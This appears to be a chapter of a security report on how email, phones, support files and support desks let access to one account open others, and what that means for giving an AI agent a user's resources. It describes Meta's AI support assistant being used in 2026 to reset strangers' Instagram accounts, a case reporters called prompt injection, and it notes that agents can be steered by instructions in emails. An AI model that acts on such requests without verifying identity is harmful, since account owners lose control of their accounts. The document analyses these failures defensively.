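By 2024 second factors were much more common. Wang and colleagues tested 50 major sites between August and October of that year and found that 33 offered a second factor, though only one site required it at sign-up. The sample included ten sites each for shopping, social media, entertainment and travel, and five each for email and finance. They logged in to each site, reset the password, turned on the second factor where they could, and reset the password again. A second researcher repeated the procedure. This is the most recent of the detailed surveys and the first to measure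 how a site's login and reset rules work together.

To combine the rules, they wrote them as logical expressions. X stands for access to the account, P for the password, E for a code or link sent by email, and S for a code sent by text message or phone call. The arrow ⇐ means "follows from" and ∧ means "and". Suppose a site requires the password and a texted code at login, but lets customers reset the password with a texted code alone:

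X ⇐ P ∧ S

P ⇐ S

Anyone who has S can obtain P, so S can replace P in the first line. This gives X ⇐ S ∧ S, which is the same as

X ⇐ S

The site requires two proofs, but access to the customer's text messages is enough to provide both. If the site sends the reset by email instead, the same substitution gives X ⇐ E ∧ S, and an intruder needs access to both the email and the text messages. These expressions describe the same routes as an access graph. For sites with many alternatives, Wang and colleagues simplified the expressions with Karnaugh maps, a charting method from circuit design.

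The table shows how many sites someone can get into with each item if they are willing to reset passwords. "Phone" covers text messages, passkeys and the codes from an authenticator app. A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces the password, and the owner usually unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN. The third row was counted from the simplified expressions that Wang and colleagues list, and the other rows are their own totals.

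| What someone holds | Second factor off (49 sites) | Second factor on (33 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 44 (89.8%) | 6 (18.2%) |
| Text messages | 31 (63.3%) | 9 (27.3%) |
| Mailbox and text messages | 48 (98.0%) | 25 (75.8%) |
| Phone without its mail | 34 (69.4%) | 23 (69.7%) |
| Phone with its mail | 48 (98.0%) | 33 (100%) |

The mailbox alone opens 44 of 49 accounts when the second factor is off and 6 of 33 when it is on. A user who turned it on everywhere could give an agent the mailbox with much less risk.

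In the third row, with the second factor on, the mailbox opens six sites and text messages open nine. Three sites are in both groups, so 12 sites open to one or the other, but someone who holds both can get into 25. A user who judged each resource tolerable on its own would badly underestimate the access they give together. An agent that works on a phone, or on a laptop that displays the phone's messages, has both.

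At those 12 sites, the second factor adds almost no protection against someone who already holds the right single item, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title. Passkeys have not removed the problem, because although 14 of the 33 sites accepted them, none of the 50 relied on them alone, and the older ways into an account remained available.

Wang and colleagues tested only the automated procedures, not customer support. Amft, Krause and colleagues had tested support earlier, in *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023). In August and September 2022 they opened accounts at 71 sites and turned on a second factor, in most cases an authenticator app. A week later they tried to get back in with the password and the mailbox but without the second factor. Where no automated procedure helped, they wrote to support, saying they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet.

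The researchers recovered 37 of the 71 accounts, or 52.1%. Access to the mailbox alone was enough for 26 of them, about 37% of the 71. (The 52.1% covers recovery by any means, though Wang and colleagues cite it as the share recovered through email alone.) Four sites restored access at the first request without asking any questions. Others required details such as the account's creation date or the customer's internet provider, and some of those answers were in the inbox too. Two sites for business customers sent the request to the account's administrator for approval. The account had only one user, so the request arrived in the same mailbox, and the researchers approved it themselves.

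Ten other sites refused to make an exception for anyone without the second factor or the recovery method chosen at the start. Thirteen demanded an identity card, a bank receipt or something similar, which the researchers declined to send. In six cases they found no way to contact support, often because they had no paid account. The researchers' accounts were also new and nearly empty, which some support staff treated as a reason to let the customer back in and others as a reason to tell the customer to start again. An account with ten years of purchases might be easier or harder to recover.

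Amft and colleagues also compared the sites' actual recovery procedures with their published ones. In their wider survey of 1,303 sites with a second factor, about a quarter had no public information about how to recover an account after losing that factor. At the 71 sites they tested, the procedure never completely matched the help pages. Nine sites restored the account after explicitly warning that it would be lost. An access graph based on the published rules would have missed these routes, as would one based on Apple's written policy in 2012.

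Three of the 71 sites removed the second factor only after a wait of 3 to 14 days, during which they sent repeated warnings to the mailbox. The delay protects an owner who reads the warnings, but Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who controls the mailbox can delete them. An agent that sorts its owner's mail might also archive them without any bad intent.

In *Lost & Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Rao and Sonkeri (2025) examined the recovery procedures in more detail at 22 popular sites, all of which offered a second factor. They found at least one weakness at every site and 15 kinds of weakness overall. Some are serious, such as failing to ask for the second factor during recovery, or leaving an intruder logged in after the owner has reset the password. Others, such as the lack of an activity log, are comparatively minor, so the result of 22 out of 22 doesn't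 measure how many accounts an intruder could take over. The talk's more useful observation is that logins have moved from passwords to fingerprints, faces and passkeys, while recovery still depends on email and text messages. Rao and Sonkeri expect this to continue.

### Banks, login checks and other gaps in the samples

The best evidence that a partition can hold comes from financial sites. The 2018 study included six, and email alone could not reset the password at any of them. They usually required two or three proofs together. The six sites had 11 such combinations in total, while the study's 11 email providers had none. (According to the paper's text, one financial site accepted a single proof, a piece of private information such as a card number, but the results table lists no such site.) At these six sites, at least, a user who gave an agent access to the mailbox but not the bank might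 therefore have kept it out of the bank account.

Six sites are very few, however, and a second proof helps only if it is kept outside the mailbox. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Egelman and colleagues that reported credit card numbers in 16% of people's main mailboxes and social security numbers in 20%. A bank that asks for an emailed code and a social security number may therefore be asking for two things found in the same mailbox.

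The 2024 data do not settle whether a mailbox alone can open a financial account. Wang and colleagues tested five financial sites: PayPal, Chase, Wells Fargo, American Express and Citi. They assumed that an intruder might already know the owner's name, date of birth and social security number, so they did not count these as protection. A bank that required all three plus an emailed code would still appear among the 44 sites listed as opening to the mailbox alone. They also withheld the names of the sites where they found weaknesses, so readers cannot check whether any of the five are among the 44. The 2018 figure rests on different assumptions, so the close match between 89.1% in 2018 and 89.8% in 2024 is partly coincidence.

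None of the five accepted single sign-on, which removes one possible route from a Google account to the bank. Of the other 45 sites, 15 accepted it, nearly all through Google.

Most banks are missing from all of these studies because researchers cannot easily open bank accounts for an experiment. Bonneau and Preibusch excluded them for this reason, and Li and colleagues lost most of them when they dropped sites that required membership. Amft and colleagues skipped 25 sites that required an existing contract or membership and 23 that requested data such as an identity card or credit card number. Rao and Sonkeri considered only sites that did not request a real identity. Employers' internal systems are also missing. The nine-in-ten figure therefore describes shops, newspapers, social networks and hotels much better than it describes the accounts people most want to keep away from an agent.

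Login checks are the other large gap in the measurements. Li and colleagues found them at 14 sites, or 5.9%, but eight of those were among the 30 most visited, and most of the others were financial. They also cite Google's report that its own checks reduced account compromises by 99.7%. Wang and colleagues left such checks out because sites do not disclose how they work. If the checks have spread since 2018, a stranger with a stolen mailbox password would get into fewer accounts than the table suggests. An agent on its owner's computer would look like its owner and be more likely to pass the checks, so the table may be more accurate for agents than for thieves.

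Getting into an account also does not give an intruder full use of it. Li and colleagues looked at what an intruder could do inside accounts at some well-known shops. Amazon still protected deliveries to new addresses, as it had in 2012, and Walmart and Gap asked for the card's security code, but on eBay an intruder could change the shipping address without any further check. For shops like the first three, the damage from an agent with a mailbox might be a leaked order history, which is much less serious than stolen goods.

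### How people connect their own accounts

The routes around a particular mailbox also depend on its owner's choice of backup addresses and on which devices stay logged in.

Kraus, Švidroňová and Stobert (2021), in *How Do Users Chain Email Accounts Together?*, asked 23 students at a Czech university to log in to every email account they could remember and note which account each one used for recovery. The students had 138 accounts, an average of six each, and could no longer open 29 of them. The connected accounts formed 27 separate chains, or "topologies", of two to eight accounts.

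Seven students had a loop, in which two accounts were each other's backup. Anyone who gets into one can get into the other, so a list that allows one and forbids the other doesn't protect the forbidden account. Eight of the 27 chains ended in an account the student could no longer open. The abandoned Hotmail address that let an intruder into Twitter in 2009 was at the end of a chain like this. Kraus and colleagues did not check whether a stranger could have claimed any of the students' old addresses. Three chains ended in somebody else's account. Only five chains had no apparent weakness, and all five belonged to students who had protected the important accounts with a second factor.

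In four more chains, an account the student considered important had a backup the student considered unimportant. This could easily mislead a cautious user who lists the main mailbox as forbidden to an agent but allows it an old address that receives only newsletters. If the main mailbox uses the old address for recovery, the agent may still be able to get into the main mailbox. People may not remember setting this up. Twenty-one of the 23 students said they added a backup address because their email provider prompted them to, and ten found something they disliked when they saw their accounts drawn on a whiteboard. None had a university or work account at the end of a chain, although an office can often restore those in person.

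Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 people, mostly in their twenties, about their devices, passwords and accounts, and drew an access graph for each. The graphs had between 30 and 59 nodes, and the real number was probably higher, since the interviews did not aim to cover every account. Seven graphs contained at least one cycle. Three of the cycles consisted of mailboxes that could recover each other. In two others, a password manager held the password for a cloud service that gave access to the password manager.

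They also calculated which node mattered most in each graph. An access set is a combination of items that together give access to an account, with none that could be left out. A node scores one point for each access set that consists of it alone, half a point for each set of two that includes it, a third for each set of three, and so on. In 14 of the 20 graphs the highest-scoring node was a device rather than the main mailbox, and in eight of those it was the phone. Devices store passwords and keep people logged in. Every participant had at least one account that was logged in on a device and could open other accounts, and two participants had six.

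An agent that runs on its owner's computer starts from what may be the best-connected point in the graph, regardless of which accounts it is allowed to use, unless something keeps it away from the saved passwords and open sessions. Participants tended to overlook how well connected their devices were. On seeing the graph, one remarked that "everything is almost accessible if they have your phone".

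Some people had tried to keep their accounts separate, though usually to reduce spam and notifications. One used three mailboxes, for important matters, for university and for "creative" things such as social media. For two of the three, getting into either one was enough to get into the other.

Another participant's graph shows that separation is possible. One fingerprint unlocked that person's phone, tablet and computer, which gave access to the mailbox, the password manager and several other accounts. The bank account opened only on the phone and only with its own PIN. Nothing else in the graph gave access to that PIN, so an agent with every other item could not have opened the account.

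## Support files and business records that held login tokens: Okta 2023 and Salesloft Drift 2025

The surveys of account recovery leave out employers' internal systems because researchers cannot sign up for them. Public knowledge of those systems comes mostly from companies that had to explain a break-in. In two large cases, intruders found working credentials in support files and customer records. Someone sorting an office agent's resources into safe and dangerous would probably classify both as safe, since the agent can hardly answer customers or summarise their complaints without them.

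### Session tokens in Okta's support files

When a customer of the identity provider Okta reports a login problem, support staff may ask for a HAR file, a recording of what the customer's browser sent and received, to help them reproduce the fault. The file can also contain a session token, a string that the browser sends with each request to show that its user has already logged in. Anyone who copies a live session token can continue that user's session without the password, and usually without the second factor.

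An intruder had access to such files from 28 September to 17 October 2023. *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023), the first advisory by Okta's chief security officer, pointed out that the support system was separate from the login service, which was unaffected. However, the tokens in the files still worked on the login service. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), the root-cause report that followed two weeks later, counts 134 customers whose files the intruder accessed. The intruder used tokens from the files to hijack the Okta sessions of five of those customers.

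The 134 were less than 1% of Okta's customers, who numbered more than 18,000 according to Krebs on Security (2023), a security journalist's site. Far fewer sessions were hijacked, possibly because only some of the files were HAR files containing tokens, and session tokens expire. But a single hijacked session could do lasting damage. Krebs on Security notes that the tokens allowed changes to customers' accounts, such as adding authorised users. A user added by an intruder can still log in after Okta revokes the token.

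The intruder got into the support system through a service account, an account for software instead of a person, which had permission to view and update support cases. Okta found that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and that the employee's Google account held the service account's username and password. Okta considers it most likely that the intruder took them from that Google account or from a personal device. If so, the path led from the employee's private account to the service account, then to the customers' files, and then into the customers' Okta sessions. A list of Okta's resources would have left out the private account where this path began.

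Okta also had trouble detecting the intrusion. The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, and Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. BeyondTrust, a security company, made a similar report on 2 October. Okta's investigators searched the logs for opened support cases, but the intruder had gone directly to a page listing the files, which produced a different type of log entry, so they missed the downloads for 14 days. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave them a suspicious internet address, which led them to the service account three days later. Anyone who plans to let an agent read support records and monitor it through logs should expect similar gaps, since the logs may cover the usual way of reading a file better than other ways.

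In late November Okta revised its account of the damage. The intruder had also downloaded a file with the names and email addresses of all users of the support system, according to The Record, a security news site. The headline of Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023) refers to this revision. The two figures measure different losses. Names and addresses help an attacker write a convincing phishing message, but they do not open an account the way a session token does.

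Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, was one of the five customers. Its *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* reports that the company failed to replace one access token and three service account credentials taken in the Okta compromise. In November an intruder used them to get into Cloudflare's Atlassian server, a system for internal documents and project tracking, and read some documentation there. The intruder also tried and failed to reach a server in a Brazilian data centre that was not yet in use. Cloudflare ended the access on 24 November and called the operational impact extremely limited. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloudflare Hacked Following Okta Compromise*, the company had not replaced the four credentials because it assumed nobody was using them. They still worked for anyone who held them, like the lapsed Hotmail address in the Twitter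 case.

Okta disabled the service account, stopped employees from signing in to Chrome with personal Google profiles on work laptops, and added monitoring to the support system. It also let customers tie administrators' session tokens to a network location, so administrators have to log in again if their network changes. When it closed the investigation, Okta announced it was changing how long the support system keeps data and how customers' administrators get access to it. It had also added a way to grant administrator roles only for as long as someone needs them, and a second proof of identity for high-impact actions.

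The changes to the laptops and the service account block one way into the files. Tying tokens to a network also helps if a thief gets the files another way, because a copied token is useless without access to that network.

### The tokens of a chat tool

Drift is a chat tool with AI features that companies put on their websites so visitors can ask questions. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. To be useful, Drift has to connect to its customers' other systems, so it held access tokens for those systems. Many of these tokens were for Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support cases.

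Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Between March and June 2025 an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company stores its code. From there the intruder got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that the intruder used them from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce itself had no flaw and was accepting tokens its customers had approved.

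Larsen and colleagues judge that the intruder mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the records, the intruder searched them for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage and analysis service. The customer records were useful to the intruder because they might contain other companies' credentials.

Cloudflare was a victim again, and its report shows how such keys get into ordinary correspondence. The company used Drift on its website and Salesforce for customer support (Cloudflare, 2025). On 17 August the intruder exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare does not ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some paste them in when describing a problem. The company searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens, and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious activity connected with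 any of them.

The intruder did not get the attachments to these cases, so the 104 tokens were all in the text. An administrator who remembered Okta's HAR files might have let an agent read the text of support cases but not the attachments, and the agent could still have read every token. Whether a support case is safe to read depends on what people outside the company have typed into it, and they can add to it at any time. An administrator could scan the text before the agent reads it. Cloudflare ran such a scan after the theft, but it was looking for its own tokens, whose format it knew. A password for some other system, written out in a sentence, is much harder to detect.

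The first statements about Drift also understated how far the breach extended. Salesloft said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, two days after publishing its report, Google added that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts in Google Workspace, Google's office suite. At Elastic, a software company, the email connection exposed one mailbox, although the company's Salesforce data was untouched. Google and Salesloft then advised customers to treat every system connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

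Two other boundaries limited the intrusion. The email tokens opened only accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company. Salesloft's main product ran on systems separate from Drift's, and Mandiant found no sign of anything beyond limited reconnaissance there. In both cases, a technical limit on which systems would accept which credentials kept the intruder out.

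Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn it was affected until the 23rd. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on the 16th, after replacing credentials, shortening sessions on its internal systems and reducing privileges. Cloudflare disconnected all outside products from its Salesforce system, reconnected them with new credentials, and now replaces those credentials every week.

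### Why a stolen token failed at Okta

Okta was also a Drift customer, and the intruder tried one of the stolen tokens on its Salesforce system. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempt failed because the system accepted connections only from listed internet addresses. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) adds that Okta had required controls of this kind from its important software suppliers since late 2023. It credits these controls with protecting Okta again in autumn 2025, when intruders obtained tokens for more than 200 organisations from Gainsight, another product that connects to Salesforce.

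A thief held a valid token and could not use it, which is good evidence that the restriction works, although Okta sells security products and has an interest in publicizing the incident. In an access graph, the restriction means that a route that required only the token now also requires a connection from the right network.

The control is less common than its simplicity suggests. Companies have to set up the address lists by hand and need information from every supplier, according to CyberScoop, a security news site. Okta says many suppliers do not offer the feature at all.

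Restricting tokens to approved addresses is also a better defence against thieves than against agents. An agent working on the company's own network may already have an approved address, so a token it finds in a customer record could work. Okta describes a second method, DPoP, that would cover this case by cryptographically tying a token to the program that requested it. An agent that found such a token in a support ticket could not use it.

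### Vercel and a grant to an AI tool

In April 2026 an intruder broke into Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, partly through an AI tool's access to the company's workspace. Vercel (2026) confirms that the incident began at Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. The intruder used access gained there to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and through it reached the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems.

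Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) describes the tool as an office suite in which AI agents could make presentations and spreadsheets and, if the user agreed, act in the user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings apparently let an individual employee do. Context AI discovered an intrusion in March and shut the product down, but learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens as well.

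Neither company reports that an agent misbehaved. The danger came from the access the agents were given to make them useful, which an intruder could use just as well.

Inside Vercel, the intruder reached customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value back. The intruder read variables without that mark. Vercel advised customers to treat any keys, access tokens and database passwords in those variables as exposed and to replace them. This small-scale partition of resources into safe and dangerous classes failed because a variable's class depended on whether someone had remembered to mark it. Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults and an overview of each team's variables. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

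### The clean source principle

Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* gives a general enterprise security rule for dependencies like these. The rule, called the clean source principle, requires "all security dependencies to be as trustworthy as the ...". Anything that can control an object is a security dependency of that object. An account's security dependencies include a mailbox that receives its password resets and a support desk that can reset it.

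The rule can be written in the terms of the access graph. Give every item v a trust level ℓ(v), with higher levels for items that need more protection. If a single item u is enough to open v, the rule requires

ℓ(u) ≥ ℓ(v)

The requirement carries along a chain. If u opens v, and v opens w, then u must be at least as trustworthy as w, even if nobody who looks after u has heard of w. Each item must therefore match the most valuable thing in its reachable set:

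ℓ(u) ≥ max { ℓ(x) : x ∈ R({u}) }

Some routes require several items together, such as a password and a texted code. For these, only one of the items needs to have the same level as what they open. Items below a given level then cannot open anything at or above it, alone or together. An agent restricted to those items could not reach the dangerous class, so a partition that follows the rule is sound if the graph is complete.

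Microsoft used to apply the idea by sorting a company's systems into three tiers. The top tier, Tier 0, held the systems that control everyone's access. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* now calls it the control plane and extends it to all systems that decide who may access what. Below it are the systems for managing computers and software, and the applications and data. The old Tier 2 has become the routes by which people and programs use these systems and data, and Microsoft counts AI agents among these routes. Under Microsoft's *Enterprise access model*, nobody should be able to control a higher plane from a lower one.

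Companies find this hard to achieve. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) describes a private GitHub repository whose users log in through Entra, Microsoft's identity provider. Entra copies its users from Active Directory, Microsoft's older system for managing the accounts on a company's network, so the repository depends on Active Directory, though the repository's administrator may never think about it. In roughly 95% of the companies where SpecterOps has installed its software, the group containing all ordinary users had some path to Tier 0. The share among all companies may be lower, because SpecterOps sells software for finding such paths and its customers are not a random sample. But the figure covers hundreds of customers, some of which had already worked with Microsoft to separate their tiers. These customers found that many paths remained,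 and that small changes to permissions had gradually eroded a separation that took more than a year to build.

A company in this position can remove the paths or protect every ordinary account as strictly as an administrator's. Sometimes only removal is possible. Okta could not guard an employee's personal Google account as strictly as its customers' administrator sessions, so it kept that account off its laptops. In Honan's case, nobody could have kept the last four digits of a card as secret as an Apple ID, so Apple had to stop accepting them as proof of identity.

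### The rule applied to an agent's mailbox

The user who wanted an agent to book her train and hotel could classify her resources by this rule. Suppose she considers her cloud storage and work account dangerous, and her main mailbox can be used to reset at least one of them. The table shows the results, including one row for an agent she uses at work.

| Resource | What it can open | Class under the rule |
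|---|---|---|
| Main mailbox | Cloud storage, shops, perhaps the work account | Dangerous |
| Old address for newsletters | Main mailbox, if it is the backup address | Dangerous |
| Phone | Texted codes and the mailbox | Dangerous |
| Laptop | Saved passwords and open sessions | Dangerous |
| Customer records at work | Any system whose keys someone has pasted in | Dangerous unless checked |
| Calendar, through a token for the calendar alone | Probably nothing further | Safe |
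| Rail and hotel sites, without logging in | Nothing further | Safe |

With only the safe resources, the agent can compare trains and hotels and put a proposed itinerary in the calendar. It cannot enter the hotel's sign-up code, find the booking reference or notice that check-in has moved to four o'clock, so the user has to do most of the booking herself.

Turning on second factors helps less than one might think from the measurements. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the mailbox alone was still enough to open six accounts with second factors on. The rule rates a mailbox by the most valuable account it opens, so if one of those six is valuable, the mailbox is as dangerous as before. A user whose six accounts are all with shops and newspapers could classify the mailbox as safe, but she would have to draw her access graph to know this.

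The rule does allow an agent to use a dangerous resource if the agent is equally trustworthy. For a human administrator this means, among other things, using a computer that the company has built to its own security standards. An agent also depends on its developer, as Vercel found when a small company's cloud account controlled part of its workspace, and on whatever it reads, if it may follow instructions in the text. Strangers' emails are among the least trustworthy sources, so an agent that reads them and can be steered by them would break the rule in any mailbox that gives access to something valuable. The agent could comply by reading only mail from trusted senders, but that would exclude mail from a hotel she has never stayed at.

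Microsoft makes an exception for personal devices that employees use for everyday work. It considers the risk acceptable for most organisations because these devices can reach only systems and data of relatively low value, and it refuses to extend the exception to more sensitive systems. A company could similarly let agents use mailboxes that don't give access to anything important. Most people's main mailbox would qualify only if they first changed which accounts it can be used to reset, or if the agent's permissions kept it from reading the reset messages.

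Microsoft also warns that overly strict security leads people to work outside the approved systems. If the user's agent can only look up trains, an obvious way to make it more useful is to give it her mailbox password.

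## Support desks that reset accounts: Marks and Spencer 2025 and Meta's AI assistant 2026

An agent that books hotels will eventually have to contact customer support, perhaps to correct a misspelt name on a reservation. Support desks can often replace a customer's password or change the address that receives password resets, yet most people would class a support chat as safe because it needs no access to the user's accounts. In an access graph, a desk with these powers is a route into every account it serves, open to anyone who can supply what the desk accepts as proof of identity. Apple's telephone staff provided such a route in the Honan case.

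### An impersonation at Marks and Spencer

Intruders got into the systems of Marks and Spencer (M&S), a British retailer, on 17 April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a committee of MPs that July that they got in by social engineering, which he called a euphemism for impersonation (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said they "appeared as an individual, with their details", rather than simply turning up and asking for a new password, and that a third party was part of the point of entry. He did not say whom they had deceived or what that person then did for them.

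Other accounts differ on how the intruders got in. Claims Journal's *M&S Says April Cyberattack Caused by Third-Party Impersonation* (2025) took Norman to mean that they had impersonated one of the company's third-party users. Ames and Bain, in *Beyond the Breach*, a set of slides on an Isle of Man government website, list a supplier's stolen credentials and "help desk impersonation". By the latter they mean that the attackers posed as IT support staff, not that they deceived the support desk. They also put the suspected first entry in February, two months before Norman's date. Norman's evidence confirms an impersonation and the involvement of a third party. His remark about asking for a new password suggests that somebody at a support desk gave the intruders access, but he never mentioned a desk.

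M&S noticed the intruders on 19 April, during the Easter weekend, and told the public three days later. It shut down many of its own systems to defend itself, but its corporate affairs director told the committee that more than half of the systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack. The shops stayed open and staff went back to methods they had not used for thirty years, but the company took no online orders for more than six weeks, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025). Norman expected service to look normal to customers by the end of July, and work on the background systems to last into October or November.

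The company estimated the attack would cost it £300 million in profit before insurance and savings, and TheIndustry.fashion reports that it hoped to recover up to half. Norman said each week without online sales cost roughly £10 million, so six weeks would account for only about a fifth of the estimate. He did not break down the rest.

Norman gave two reasons why M&S was hard to defend. About 50,000 people, including contractors, work on its systems, and an attacker has to get lucky with only one of them. The systems also mix old and new, which made it hard to divide them into compartments that would stop an intruder from moving between them. He advised other companies to map rigorously how their systems connect and who has access to each. That map would be an access graph, and an administrator who sorted an office agent's resources without one would be guessing. When M&S began to restore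 its systems, staff could work on them only from inside a protected data centre.

### Instagram accounts and Meta's assistant

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, released an AI support assistant widely in March 2026. According to Meta (2026), the assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings, and it typically responded in under five seconds. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. An undated Meta product page adds that the assistant can change a user's contact information. A support tool that can change contact information for someone who is not logged in can change who controls the account, so its security depends on how it verifies that person's identity.

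According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, the company discovered on 31 May that outsiders were using an AI-assisted recovery tool to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. If someone requested a reset using an email address that did not belong to the account, the system sent the reset link to that address when it should have refused. The outsider could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. The attackers also said their method had failed on every account with two-factor authentication, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

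The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach from 17 April. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security) gives the number as "at least 20,225". "At most" may be more accurate, because the letter to Nebraska describes that state's count of 37 as an upper bound, explaining that the real owners may have requested some of the resets.

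The attackers seized accounts belonging to the beauty retailer Sephora, a senior US Space Force official and the Obama White House, whose page was dormant, according to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). Meta confirmed that the Obama account was hacked but disputed that the hacker used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, got her account back in five to ten minutes. Many of the attackers wanted short account names, like the one Honan's attackers wanted in 2012, because collectors pay for them. The intruders may also have been able to read private messages, dates of birth and contact details. Meta's list of exposed information includes connected accounts and linked services, so the damage may have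 extended beyond Instagram for some owners.

Meta disabled the tool on the day the flaw was discovered and cancelled all outstanding reset links from the faulty path. It required a security check on the affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. It said that it would fix the email address comparison before relaunching the tool, and that it was reviewing similar recovery procedures on its other platforms.

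### Which check failed

Meta and the press disagree about where the fault lay. In Meta's account the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and a bug in a separate piece of code kept the system from properly comparing the address it received with the one on file. Most of the reporting, which began with the news site 404 Media, blames the assistant. The experts who spoke to Reuters said that attackers had persuaded the chatbot to act without independent proof of identity, and they classed the attack as prompt injection. (The term fits loosely, because the attackers talked to the assistant themselves and did not need to plant text in something it would read for another user.)

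The two sides also describe different outcomes. Meta says the system sent a link to the wrong address. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) says the assistant changed the address on the account, and The Next Web says it linked the attacker's address to the account. Having the attacker's address on the account would be worse for the owner, because the attacker could request another reset after the owner chose a new password.

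Both explanations of the fault could be partly true. The model may have accepted requests it should have questioned, and the code behind it may then have failed to stop them. Meta's explanation is more specific, and Meta gave it to a state attorney general, to whom a false statement would be risky. Meta also has an obvious interest in placing the fault outside its AI. The experts had no such interest, but they were commenting from outside the company, two days before the date of Meta's letter. A log of what the assistant received and what actions it requested would probably settle the question, but Meta's letter contains nothing like that.

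The dates are uncertain too. Quartz (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that people on Telegram had discussed the flaw since March. If some of them were already using it, Meta's total may leave out the earliest victims. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta’s AI chatbot* reports an emergency fix on 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem. More users reported losing their accounts on 2 June, the day after Meta announced that the issue was resolved, though some of them may only have run into Meta's own security check. Some people on Telegram also claimed that the method still worked.

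### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has legitimate rights and uses them for the wrong party. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, kept statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory. Tymshare therefore gave it the right to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler was allowed to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

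Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it "serves two masters" and cannot keep their authority apart. Let O be the set of files that the compiler may write in its own right, and U the set that the user may write. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to a file f whenever

f ∈ O ∪ U

The correct test was f ∈ O for the statistics and f ∈ U for the debugging output. The second test would have protected the billing file, which was in O but not in U. But the compiler had no way to specify to the operating system whose authority to use.

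Having the compiler check for particular file names would not have fixed this, since it would have needed a new rule whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare gave programs a way to choose between their two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a single item that both identifies a file and permits its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot name it as the output.

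Meta's recovery system fits this description well. It had a legitimate right to issue reset links, and it used that right for people who had no claim to the accounts. Such a failure doesn't require deception. In Hardy's story, the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler an additional right. Meta's statement that its tool functioned as intended is compatible with the same kind of failure. A reset link is a capability, because it identifies an account and permits a change to it. It is normally safe because the company sends it only to the address on file, but because of the bug, the system sent it to whoever asked.

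The comparison is weaker on one point, because Tymshare's operating system had a record of who was running the compiler and which files that person could write. A recovery desk serves people who cannot log in, so it must treat U as empty until it has identified them. If it acted only on rights that the requester had already shown, it would have to turn everyone away. Meta's planned repair avoids this by relying on the address on file. That works for someone who has forgotten a password, but someone who has also lost the old mailbox needs another form of proof, which stronger recovery rules would have to cover.

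The M&S case is a poor fit for the confused deputy. If a support desk did reset an account for the intruders, it used its rights for the wrong party, as a confused deputy does, but its mistake was about who was asking. There was no such mistake in the Tymshare case. A check on whether the person was entitled to a new password would have passed, because the intruders were posing as someone who was. The desk needed a better way of telling people apart, and a capability would have helped only if the real employee already had one and the impostor could not get it. If the intruders instead posed as the support staff, as Ames and Bain say, the desk was not a deputy.

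### Would a human clerk have noticed?

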